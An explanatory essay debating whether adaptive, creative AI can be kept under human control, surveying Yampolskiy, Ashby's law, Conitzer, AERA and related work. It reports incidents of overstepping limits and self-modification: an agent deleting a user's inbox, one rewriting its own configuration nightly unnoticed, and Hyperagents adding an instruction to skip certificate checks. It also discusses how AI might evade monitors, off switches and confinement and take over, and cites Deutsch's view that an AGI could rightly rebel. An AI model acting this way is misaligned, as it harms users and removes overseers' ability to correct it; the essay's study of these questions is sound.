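# Whether human-like adaptability and creativity make AI safety problems unavoidable

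## The dispute and its terms

Human-like AI is AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual work people do, including work that nobody prepared it for. Its internal workings need not resemble a person's. Researchers disagree about whether people could control such a system. Some hold that any AI of this kind must adapt, improve itself and create without fixed limits, and that these abilities put it beyond reliable control. Others think people can control it through limits and continuing oversight. A third group trusts safety engineering only for AI confined to a bounded domain, such as playing Go or predicting how proteins fold, and would prefer that nobody build human-like AI.

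The idea behind the dispute goes back at least to the early 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good was speculating about self-improving machines. Good (1962) supposed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations. Good (1965) made his better-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided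 it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he declined to forecast what would come after it. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The modern argument about control starts from this inability to predict the principles behind later machines.

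### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Human-like AI must adapt, improve itself and create, without fixed limits.
2. Nobody can fully specify or test in advance a system that does these things.
3. Without full specification and testing in advance, people do not have control of a system.
4. So whoever builds human-like AI will have control problems that they cannot avoid.

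Good's reasoning supports only part of premise 1. A machine that can do all intellectual work can also design machines, but this does not imply that it must change itself to count as human-like.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) contrasts a chess engine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a machine that thinks as people do. Chess engines have had the same goal since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, and every improvement has confined their search more tightly to moves likely to reach it. An AGI could also play chess, but it could decide mid-game to pursue an interesting position instead of a win, or invent another game. Deutsch says an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that no fixed test determines what counts as a successful output for a given input.

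The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes an earlier passage in which Deutsch applies this to dark matter. Suppose a programmer wanted software that could produce new explanations of dark matter, and tested it against a list of acceptable ones. The programmer would already have thought of every explanation on the list, so the software could pass the test without producing anything new. This is a good argument against specifying the results people want from a creative system, but it less clearly rules out specifying what they forbid. A rule against sending money without approval can be definite whatever the truth about dark matter. Deutsch does say that, without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think, but limiting thoughts is different from limiting actions.

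### Adaptation, self-modification and creativity

Adaptation is change in a system's behaviour through experience, and it can happen in three places. One is within a session, as when a chatbot takes a user's correction into account for the rest of a conversation. The change need not outlast the session, but problems can still arise before the session ends. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe a reported incident with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which was working through a user's email and had been told to confirm before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed the earlier context and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely.

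A system can also adapt through stored memory, which lasts from one session to the next. In another report that Sheth and colleagues cite, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the drift in its behaviour for two weeks. A system can also adapt through its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved this way by playing against itself. Changes to the weights are harder to correct than changes to a configuration file, because they are spread over a great many numbers rather than written in a line that a person can read and delete.

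A system self-modifies when it changes its own weights, code, tools, memory or rules for learning. The nightly job was both adaptation and self-modification. Ordinary training is adaptation but not self-modification, because the developers' procedure makes the changes.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system builds or becomes a better one, which then does the same. The term has a vague boundary. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether it still applies if people must carry out some of the steps, and remarks that, in this weaker sense, AI already speeds up the development of its successors. In a small experiment as an ordinary user, he also asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt and tried to improve the model when he asked. The new model was far weaker than the one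 that made it. Conitzer takes this to show that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but the experiment does not show that AI can design a better successor.

Researchers commonly define a creative product or process as one that is both novel and valuable (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024, *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*). By this definition, a creative process need not go on forever and may stay within bounds, as when somebody finds a new solution to a set problem. An open-ended system keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts this definition into mathematical form and gives AlphaGo in training as an example. People can study its play and improve against it, but it keeps finding strategies that beat them. AlphaGo is therefore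 open-ended, although it plays only Go. Hughes and colleagues regarded the foundation models of 2024, the large models behind chatbots, as general but not open-ended. The claim in their title is about superhuman AI, so premise 1, which concerns human-like AI, needs a separate argument.

### Control and safety engineering

Control is people's ability to keep a system's behaviour within limits they set, and to correct or stop it. People can have more or less of it. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without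 being told to stop, because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good. By then the car may be acting in the passenger's interest, but the passenger no longer sets the limits. Yampolskiy thinks a trade-off between control and safety is unavoidable, since people in charge can give foolish or malicious orders, while putting a machine in charge leaves people without control.

He also thinks the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe. He does not accept partial safety as enough where human extinction is a possible outcome.

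Safety engineering uses a different standard. Engineers identify a system's hazards, set operating limits, test and monitor against those limits, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They don't have to prove that a failure, such as a lift falling, is impossible. For AI agents, the survey *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists hazard analysis, fail-safe behaviour, performance that degrades within bounds, and ways to stop safely or hand over to a person. Sheth and colleagues adapt the approach to systems that keep changing. They would estimate the expected harm of a system's future outputs and accept those below a threshold. This estimate goes out of date, because engineers may learn little about later, more novel outputs from those that looked safe under today's assessment.

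Specification, the other word in premises 2 and 3, means stating what a system should and should not do. It can go wrong even for simple machines. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might discover that it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. Scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designer did not want is called specification gaming.

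*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats specification, verification (checking that the system works as specified) and control (monitoring and intervention) as separate tasks. If they are separate, people who could not fully specify a system or test it beforehand might still keep some control over it by monitoring it and intervening, a possibility that Premise 3 has to rule out.

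### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who want to avoid these difficulties often recommend "narrow" AI, but the word causes much confusion. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) classifies every existing AI system as narrow, including large language models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts language models as general-purpose AI because they can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) sorts agents by the scope of tasks they support. By that test, Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and reach the internet, is general-purpose. An agent built on a similar model that could only rebook flights would be domain-specific.

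"Narrow", "bounded" and "frozen" describe three separate properties of a system. A narrow system is competent in only one field. A bounded system has inputs, actions and effects that its makers limit in advance to a specified domain. A frozen system has weights and code that do not change after release, however general its abilities.

| System | Ability | Deployment | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
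| Tic-tac-toe program | Narrow | Bounded | Frozen |
| Thermostat that learns a household's habits | Narrow | Bounded | Keeps learning |
| Public chatbot with fixed weights and code | General | Open to almost any request | Frozen |
| The same model, able only to rebook flights | General | Bounded | Frozen |
| Share-trading program on a public market | Narrow | Not bounded, since its trades move prices for others | Frozen or learning |

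The thermostat keeps learning, but it can only use what it learns to turn the heating up or down between set temperatures, whereas the frozen chatbot can discuss law, cookery and chemistry. A system built on a frozen model can also still adapt within a session and, if it has a memory file, between sessions.

Yampolskiy's example of a safe system is a static tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify line by line and which he calls fully controllable. The program is narrow, bounded and frozen, so one cannot tell from this example which property makes it safe. A proposal to keep AI "narrow" is also unclear until its author says which of these properties they mean.

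### What "unavoidable" can mean

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. On one reading, it means no general proof of safety is possible. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question about programs undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. By Rice's theorem, most questions about what programs do are undecidable. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on two uses of "impossible," one referring to a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the other meaning "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he seeks the mathematical kind. Such a result would still allow proofs about particular programs, including the tic-tac-toe player.

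"Unavoidable" can also mean that failure happens in practice unless somebody takes unusual care. The OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's email is evidence for this reading but is irrelevant to the mathematical one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers lack strong enough incentives to adopt them. If so, failure may be the default even though it is preventable.

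It can also mean that competition will lead to uncontrollable systems even if nobody wants them. Conitzer describes a meeting on AI safety in October 2026 where some participants saw recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started it but each company or country does better by starting. Others rejected the comparison. This reading is about what people will do, so it could be true even of a technology that careful people could control perfectly.

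Writers easily shift between these readings. Yampolskiy's survey of opinion includes a "theorem" that the global control problem, keeping every advanced AI under control, has no solution. One of its proofs starts with a program that has already been proven safe. Someone then removes the safety features and spreads the altered copy so widely that it can't be recalled. The proof assumes that a program can be proven safe, and its conclusion depends entirely on what people might do afterwards.

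### Where the three views part

Yampolskiy accepts the whole argument for the most advanced systems. He accepts premise 3 largely because he demands complete assurance, and by that standard a system that nobody can fully test is uncontrolled. He also expects advancing technology to eventually force people to face the hardest case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, which adds the competitive reading, or something close to it, to his position.

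People who think such systems can be governed mostly dispute premise 3. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable, and favor continually updated oversight and constraints over a single certification at release. They do not claim to have made this work, and they want the research done before large-scale deployment. Ecoffet and colleagues also leave room to doubt premise 2. Small changes at the start of an open-ended search can have unpredictable effects, but the search may also have higher-level regularities that people can predict and use.

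Someone who holds the bounded-domain view can accept all three premises about human-like AI and still deny that anyone has to build it. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that "Tool AI" can provide almost everything people want and is probably manageable in principle. The essay's website warns that unchecked development of autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI will "almost inevitably" lead to human replacement, but says this does not have to happen. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler gave a reason to think people could do without the riskier kind of AI. He expected that by the time strongly self-modifying agents become easy to build, the world would probably already have superintelligent-level capabilities, and such agents would be much less useful.

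Deutsch fits none of the three camps. He accepts that an AGI must be free to create and that nobody can specify its results, and he concedes AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But he regards an AGI as a person, so building one with a forced purpose would be like enslaving it, and it would be entitled to rebel. He rejects control as a goal, and his safeguard is to give AGIs full rights and a place in an open society.

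## The view that control cannot be assured

Unlike Deutsch, Yampolskiy wants people to control human-like AI, but he thinks they will fail. His argument concerns the worst case he can identify, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself. He chose it because anyone who could control that system could presumably control easier ones. But even if nobody can control the worst case, people might still control a human-level system that does not improve itself, and he leaves such cases to future work. Other arguments for the same view apply to much less capable machines, and one does not depend on any assumption about intelligence.

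### Losing either safety or authority

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that none of his four kinds of control can guarantee both safety and human authority. Explicit control gives a passenger in a self-driving car complete authority, but if the passenger orders the car to stop on a highway, stopping at once may be fatal. A more capable machine can do more harm by following a careless or malicious order exactly.

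Under implicit control, the machine already overrules the passenger about when to stop, and under aligned control it relies on a guess about what the passenger wants. As the guesses improve, people have less reason to insist that the machine ask first, and a machine that never asks is under delegated control. Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor authority. He holds that autonomy rises and control falls as systems become more capable, and illustrates this with a diagram of two curves, not measurements. He also allows that people could give up some capability to keep some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. Safety engineers would mostly be content with that, but Yampolskiy is not, because he accepts no remaining risk of extinction.

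He offers a short proof against explicit control. Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" Whether it obeys or disobeys, it violates the order, so he counts it as uncontrolled. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's capability, so it applies equally to a phone's voice assistant, which suggests it establishes little. A machine that refuses a contradictory order can stay within its limits, and its owner can still switch it off. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but people can control a machine that doesn't.

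His case against delegated control is stronger, and it includes good reasons not to give an AI the final say. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy objects that people changed that much would no longer be us, and that we might find their values unacceptable. They might decide that nobody should have children. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's story of a benevolent superintelligence that concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings.

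But he goes further and claims that any useful superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would have little to offer. This doesn't follow. A doctor can share a patient's wish to live and still know far more about which drug will work.

Yampolskiy also makes the broader claim that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He argues that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would first need a controlled superintelligence, and to control that they would need another. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom he quotes, agree that people might find it nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that was trying to escape. But they argue that because designers choose the system's goals, they may be able to build one that doesn't try.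 The disagreement is therefore about how reliably designers can choose the goals of a system that learns, and experiments can help answer that question.

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the control problem has a solution, and says nobody has published a proof that it does. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about its difficulty unless they lead to a proof of impossibility. The lack of a proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy also predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail in some way. He gives no date or scale for the failures, so a minor fault decades from now would fit the prediction as well as a catastrophe would.

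### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A more general limit on control comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organisations. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature, and a disturbance is anything that pushes the quantity away from where it should be.

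In a simple example, a dial with positions 0 to 5 should always read 0. Each day something pushes it forward from 0 by zero to five clicks. An operator sees the push and may turn the dial back, but only by certain amounts.

| Clicks the operator can turn back | Readings that remain possible, at best |
|---|---|
| 0 only | Six (0 to 5) |
| 0 or 3 | Three (0, 1 and 2) |
| 0, 2 or 4 | Two (0 and 1) |
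| Any number from 0 to 5 | One (0) |

With six disturbances and two responses, at least three readings remain (six divided by two). *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the law in logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction, so the variety left over is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator. In this example, the minimum is 2.58 bits minus 1 bit, or 1.58 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of three.

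When the law is applied to oversight, the person is the regulator and the AI system's behaviours are the disturbances. An adaptive system keeps producing new behaviours while the overseer's set of responses stays much the same. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses this argument against companies that would rely on a single audit to oversee a fleet of AI agents, because the agents go on choosing new courses of action after the audit. The paper calls this an application of the law rather than a proof.

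A regulator's speed matters as well as the number of responses it has. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. They also say that the law concerns the number of responses a regulator will actually use, not the number it has. A reviewer who can approve or reject an agent's actions, but always approves, has in effect one response. Conitzer gives a reason to expect reviewers to behave this way. Experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs that label a defendant high-risk, so people would find it even harder to contradict a superhuman AI.

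Yampolskiy also applies the law to the superintelligence itself. It would meet an almost unlimited range of situations, so it would have to create new knowledge to respond safely to all of them. But any limit on what it creates would take away some of the responses it needs. He also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a regulator "maximally both successful and simple" must be a model of what it regulates, and he thinks people cannot model a superintelligence. However, the theorem describes the best and simplest regulator, and a less effective or more complicated one might still be good enough.

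Overseers can also restrict the disturbances instead of matching them with responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, subtracts a further term for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to act. If a peg stops the dial from moving more than two clicks, only three disturbances remain, and an operator with three responses can always return it to 0. Similarly, if an agent has no access to money, nobody needs a response to every payment it might make.

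Restrictions also stop the agent from making payments that somebody wanted. Chin and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which rules that keep a system in line with its owner's goals usually leave it fewer ways of dealing with its surroundings. The system may also find a way around a restriction. Yampolskiy says researchers generally regard confinement, off switches and tripwires as temporary measures against a superintelligence.

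The arithmetic also assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different results. If the dial had a lever that returned it to 0 from any position, one response would be enough for all six disturbances. An off switch is such a lever, because it stops a program whatever the program is doing. It works only if stopping is an acceptable result, somebody uses it in time and the system cannot disable it. In the OpenClaw incident, the user could not reach the agent remotely while it was deleting emails. A larger set of responses would not have helped, because the fault was in the connection to the switch.

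Many disturbances also don't matter to the person in charge. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that nobody ever has absolute control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. A delivery company can use rules and bonuses to get its parcels delivered without telling drivers how to steer, and it does not care whether a driver is learning the guitar. These comparisons give only limited support to the case for oversight, because a flock cannot outwit its shepherd, and the company's approach works only if the drivers' goals agree with its own where they overlap.

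Overseers can use machines to widen their range of responses. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of AI agents, and describes a redesign in which machines handle the variety while people set boundaries and are accountable for the consequences. People then have to trust the monitoring machines, which for a superintelligence leads back to the regress that Yampolskiy describes. Present agents may not raise this problem, because a monitor that only checks whether money has left an account can be much simpler than the agent it watches.

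The law assumes nothing about intelligence, so it applies to a chatbot that no longer learns as much as to a superintelligence. It also applies to city traffic, where drivers can do far more things than the police have responses for. People manage traffic with speed limits, barriers and licences, and they accept some accidents. Accidents persist partly because, as Ashby noted in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect. If it removed every error, it would have nothing left to respond to. This limit is acceptable in a thermostat because a room half a degree too cold does no harm. Oversight that depends on learning from incidents has the same limit, which matters much more if the first serious incident could leave no chance to correct the system afterward.

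### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that a self-sufficient AI would end up serving the needs of its own hardware, whatever goals it started with. They call this "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material a system is made of. Landry developed the argument, and Ellen, whom he mentored, has presented it to AI safety researchers.

The argument assumes machinery that learns, and that runs, repairs and replaces its own parts without people. It need not be superintelligent. A fully automated economy would qualify, whereas a human-like AI in a data centre that people maintain would not. The argument then has five steps:

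1. Each part of the machinery needs certain conditions to exist, work and give rise to copies. Electronic parts tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, and they need no oxygen.
2. Parts and code vary as the machinery learns and replaces itself, and every variant has side effects on its surroundings.
3. Some side effects happen to help a variant last or spread. Those variants become more common, although nobody chose this as a goal.
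4. No control system inside the machinery can catch all these effects. Tracking the side effects of one part takes many other parts, which have side effects of their own.
5. The effects that escape therefore build up, and the surroundings drift towards conditions that suit the machinery. People cannot live in those conditions.

Ellen illustrates the third step with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite. When it infects a rat's brain, the rat loses its fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces. The parasite changes the behaviour of a far more intelligent animal without any plan. By the same reasoning, safety constraints that slow the machinery's spread would tend to disappear, because variants without them would leave more copies. Landry estimates that the process would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in less than 500 years. Ellen supports the estimate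 with reasons why the process would be fast, such as hardware that can be reproduced within months, but does not derive the number.

Landry and Ellen draw two conclusions from this. The weaker is that nobody could guarantee that the risk of human extinction stays below a chosen level. The stronger is that extinction becomes certain given enough time. The fourth step alone might support the weaker conclusion, but the stronger one depends on all five steps.

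Critics reply that a capable AI that cared about people would notice the drift and prevent it. Ellen answers with the fourth step, that the AI cannot track everything its own parts do, but it might not have to. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. Likewise, an AI could measure atmospheric oxygen and correct a fall, whichever parts had caused it. A change large enough to kill everyone would usually be visible before it did so. The remaining danger is harm that nobody thought to measure, or that builds up faster than the system can correct it.

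The third step depends on copies inheriting variations, but digital copying can be extremely accurate. Ellen objects that error correction cannot cover every level of a physical system, from its transistors to its effects on the outside world. He is probably right, but some remaining variation is not enough for selection to overcome error correction. The cells of a human body also mutate and compete, and the body keeps most of them in check for decades, though it can fail, as it does in cancer. Whether selection would outpace correction in self-maintaining machinery depends on how fast errors arise and how fast the system corrects them. Without those rates, "given enough time" could mean five centuries or many millions of years.

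The process also begins only after people have left production. While people still make the chips and run the power stations, they decide which machines to copy, as they now do with aircraft. Landry and Ellen expect competition to push people out because automated companies would do the same work more cheaply. Companies and governments could prevent this even if the five steps were sound.

### Three outcomes of recursive self-improvement

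At an October 2026 meeting, Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. In November, he wrote that people had proposed such different conditions because they imagined different outcomes. The process might stall and yield only somewhat better AI. He distinguishes three levels for the case in which it does take off.

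At the first level, the AI is a much stronger version of present AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through connections that already exist. At the second, it acts in the physical world more directly, running robot factories and perhaps building new ones, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand. At the third, it thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp, so they see the world changing but don't know what is happening.

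Conitzer compares the third level to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help the family choose a country. An AI at the third level might sincerely ask people what they thought of its decisions and get no useful answer. Control would then fail even if the AI never rebelled or deceived anyone and its off switch worked, because people could still say yes or no but would have no way of knowing which to say.

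Some people deny that the third level is possible because they think humans can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Conitzer is unsure. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human intuition, and that being able to predict results is different from seeing what they make possible. He imagines an alien that can predict the outcome of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but could never think of the wheel. Even if humans can understand anything, they might take too long. A committee that needs ten years to understand a decision cannot usefully approve one that must be made this week.

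The AI company Anthropic, in a 2026 post that Conitzer quotes, expects the outside world to slow the pace of change. For example, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner. As Conitzer reads it, this forecast falls short of the third level, and perhaps of the second. Such delays would give people more time to notice effects and intervene, but more time would not help with something they can never understand.

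Another proposal is to have AI do the alignment research, since it might understand what people cannot. Conitzer favours some help of this kind but calls relying on it for safety a "Hail Mary". Once people hand over the research completely, the AI that takes it on is the last one they will align, so they would have no later chance to correct a mistake. Even if they succeeded, and did as well as a dog might with a good owner, they would no longer be in control.

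Conitzer does not say how likely the third level is, and he doubts that anybody has thought much about it. He concludes that nobody can claim recursive self-improvement is safe while its risks are so poorly understood, which is a weaker conclusion than Yampolskiy's. It also depends on AI exceeding human-level ability. If an AI did most of the intellectual work people do, in terms they could follow, people could still judge its decisions if they had the time and made the effort.

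## The view that adaptive and creative systems can be governed

People who think adaptive systems can be governed argue that an overseer has to predict whether the limits on a system will hold, not what the system will do within them. Control may therefore not require judging every decision an AI makes, which would take more time than most overseers have. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card with a total limit of £500 and asks it to furnish an office. The company doesn't know what the agent will buy. But the bank refuses any payment that would exceed the limit, so the company knows it will spend at most £500, even if the agent finds new ways of shopping every day.

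This prediction is easier to make than one about the purchases, but it can still be wrong. The agent might find a flaw in the bank's software or talk an employee into paying with another card. A more creative agent would find more of these workarounds, so people who hold this view concede that adaptation and creativity make control harder, but they deny that control becomes impossible.

This approach also works better for some limits than others. A spending limit is easy to check, but a rule against misleading customers is not, because whoever enforces it has to judge what the agent wrote and how a customer would interpret it. For rules like this, people depend much more on the goals the agent has learned.

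### A self-improving system with fixed parts

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture intended to build limits into a system that rewrites itself. An AERA system starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers, then adds and deletes code as it gains experience.

The code the system may revise consists mostly of models, small programs that each link two patterns, roughly a cause and an effect. The system predicts the effect when it observes the cause, and if the effect is one of its goals, it makes bringing about the cause a sub-goal. It builds new models after a prediction fails or after it unexpectedly achieves a goal.

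Each model's reliability score is its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions. A new model whose only prediction was correct scores 1/2, while an older one with 98 correct predictions out of 100 scores about 0.97. New code therefore has little influence until evidence for it builds up. The system discards models that become too unreliable.

The designers fix the system's drives (its top-level goals and constraints) and its executive (the program that runs the models). They also prevent the system from rewriting how it manages its motivations, because a system that could do so might escape their constraints.

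These fixed parts leave some gaps. AERA includes functions that let a system lower the priority of some drives when it runs short of computing power. Since a constraint can be a drive, it might stay in the code but be set aside for something more urgent. The designers must also link each drive to something the system can observe. In the team's experiments, "pleasing the interviewer" meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question. A system could keep that goal unchanged and still pursue the thanks in a way nobody wanted.

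An operator cannot directly control an AERA system after release and can only give it instructions. The system weighs these against what it already knows, as a person would. This makes it harder to correct later, so safety depends on the designers having chosen the right limits at the start.

The team tested a prototype called S1 in a simulated video call. S1 watched two people talk, each represented by an avatar, and then took over the role of either one. In the first experiment, one person asked the other to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. S1 needed about two and a half minutes of observation, or 17 turns of conversation. The second experiment was an interview about recycling that used a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 was given no grammar and needed about 20 hours of observation, or 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues found no errors in S1's later conversations in either role.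 When an interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions, something S1 had never seen, S1 interrupted to keep the interview within its time limit.

S1 observed two of its developers and was tested with them, in recordings lasting tens of minutes. The team did not use the self-control functions, including the one for lowering a drive's priority. S1 also had no curiosity, so it never tried things out to fill gaps in its knowledge. The experiments show that a system can learn a skill nobody programmed into it while its top-level goals stay fixed. They give little evidence about a system that can find flaws in the computer it runs on, because S1 had neither the means nor any apparent reason to attack its own limits.

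Bas Steunebrink, a member of the team, later developed the approach as an alternative to mathematical proofs of safety. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) reports his worry that proofs rely on idealised descriptions of the world and that proof-based systems progressively lose trust in their successors. He prefers small, reversible changes that the system keeps or drops according to experience. But the system can learn from experience that a change is bad only after trying it. This is acceptable if the change causes an awkward pause in an interview, but not if it causes an agent to publish a password. To address this, Steunebrink proposes teaching the system in stages while the stakes are low and testing its understanding before going further.

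Some newer systems also revise the process that produces their improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists the checks they need, including tests on unseen tasks, repeated tests of old abilities, separation between versions and a way to roll changes back. An experiment with one such system, Hyperagents, shows why these checks are needed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents tasks involving self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has verified. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

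A rollback could have removed the instruction, but only if somebody had noticed it. Pu and colleagues find that studies of such systems focus on gains in ability and seldom test whether constraints and human oversight also survive. Chen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, identifies the field's most neglected area as measurement good enough for governance. People who want to govern these systems therefore have little evidence so far for the prediction they most need, that the limits will hold after the next round of changes.

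### When a fixed policy becomes unsafe

A developer could avoid these problems by stopping all learning at release, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that this has dangers of its own. They discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal measuring how well it is doing. Developers usually train a policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions, then freeze and release it, and retrain it when its performance drops.

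Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why a frozen policy stops fitting the world. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like. Other changes, such as ageing hardware or a shift in the market, happen regardless of what the system does. People also change what they want from it, for instance by adopting new safety rules. And some situations will be new to the system, because no finite period of training can cover everything.

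Their opponents say a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly and list its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can become less safe because conditions change after testing. A factory robot may repeat the same movement for years, but its joints wear and it becomes less accurate. An arm that stopped just short of a barrier during testing could eventually hit it, whereas an arm that kept learning might correct for the wear.

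They cite two commercial examples in support of continual learning. In 2021 Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced a system that kept learning from its matches between drivers and riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. The company first tested the system by alternating between policies in live operation, and it credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, repeats a cycle of release and data collection every one and a half to two hours. It came to make 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

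These figures measure revenue and usefulness, not safety. Both systems also learn within tight limits, since Lyft's can only pair drivers with riders and a programmer can ignore Cursor's suggestions. They are good examples of controlled learning, but weaker evidence that an agent that can send emails or run its own programs can be controlled.

Behdin and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release, which leaves out many of the harms people worry about. A recommendation system can learn from a click that somebody opened an article, but not whether the article misled them. Learning can also weaken earlier safety training, and Pu and colleagues cite studies in which even harmless further training or accumulated experience did so.

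A developer can also retrain a system periodically and test each version before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of adaptation, but they object that performance suffers when people decide when and how the system changes. For anyone concerned with control, keeping that decision with people is worth the lower performance. Behdin and colleagues also recommend supervising the system through continuous monitoring, with a fallback policy in case it misbehaves. They show that safety may require adaptation, but not that the system should direct it.

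### The comparison with people

People are adaptive and creative too, and nobody can predict what a new colleague will be doing in ten years. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) accept that an artificial general intelligence would also be unpredictable, even to someone with its full source code. They think no mathematical guarantee of its safety is possible. They argue that whether it becomes a good citizen will depend largely on its upbringing, as it does for a child.

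Societies also use checks and penalties to supplement upbringing. A bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer, however honest they both seem, and have auditors look for what they missed. The law adds penalties for people who get caught. None of these arrangements requires anyone to predict what a particular employee will do. This is good evidence against premise 3, the claim that people cannot control what they cannot fully specify and test in advance, but weaker evidence that the same arrangements would work on machines.

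Critics object that laws and institutions depend on people being roughly equal in power and speed. A thief has to sleep, can be in only one place and cannot outthink a police force. An AI system can run many copies of itself at once and act long before a court could hear the case. Penalties also deter people because they have something to lose, and it is unclear what an AI would fear losing.

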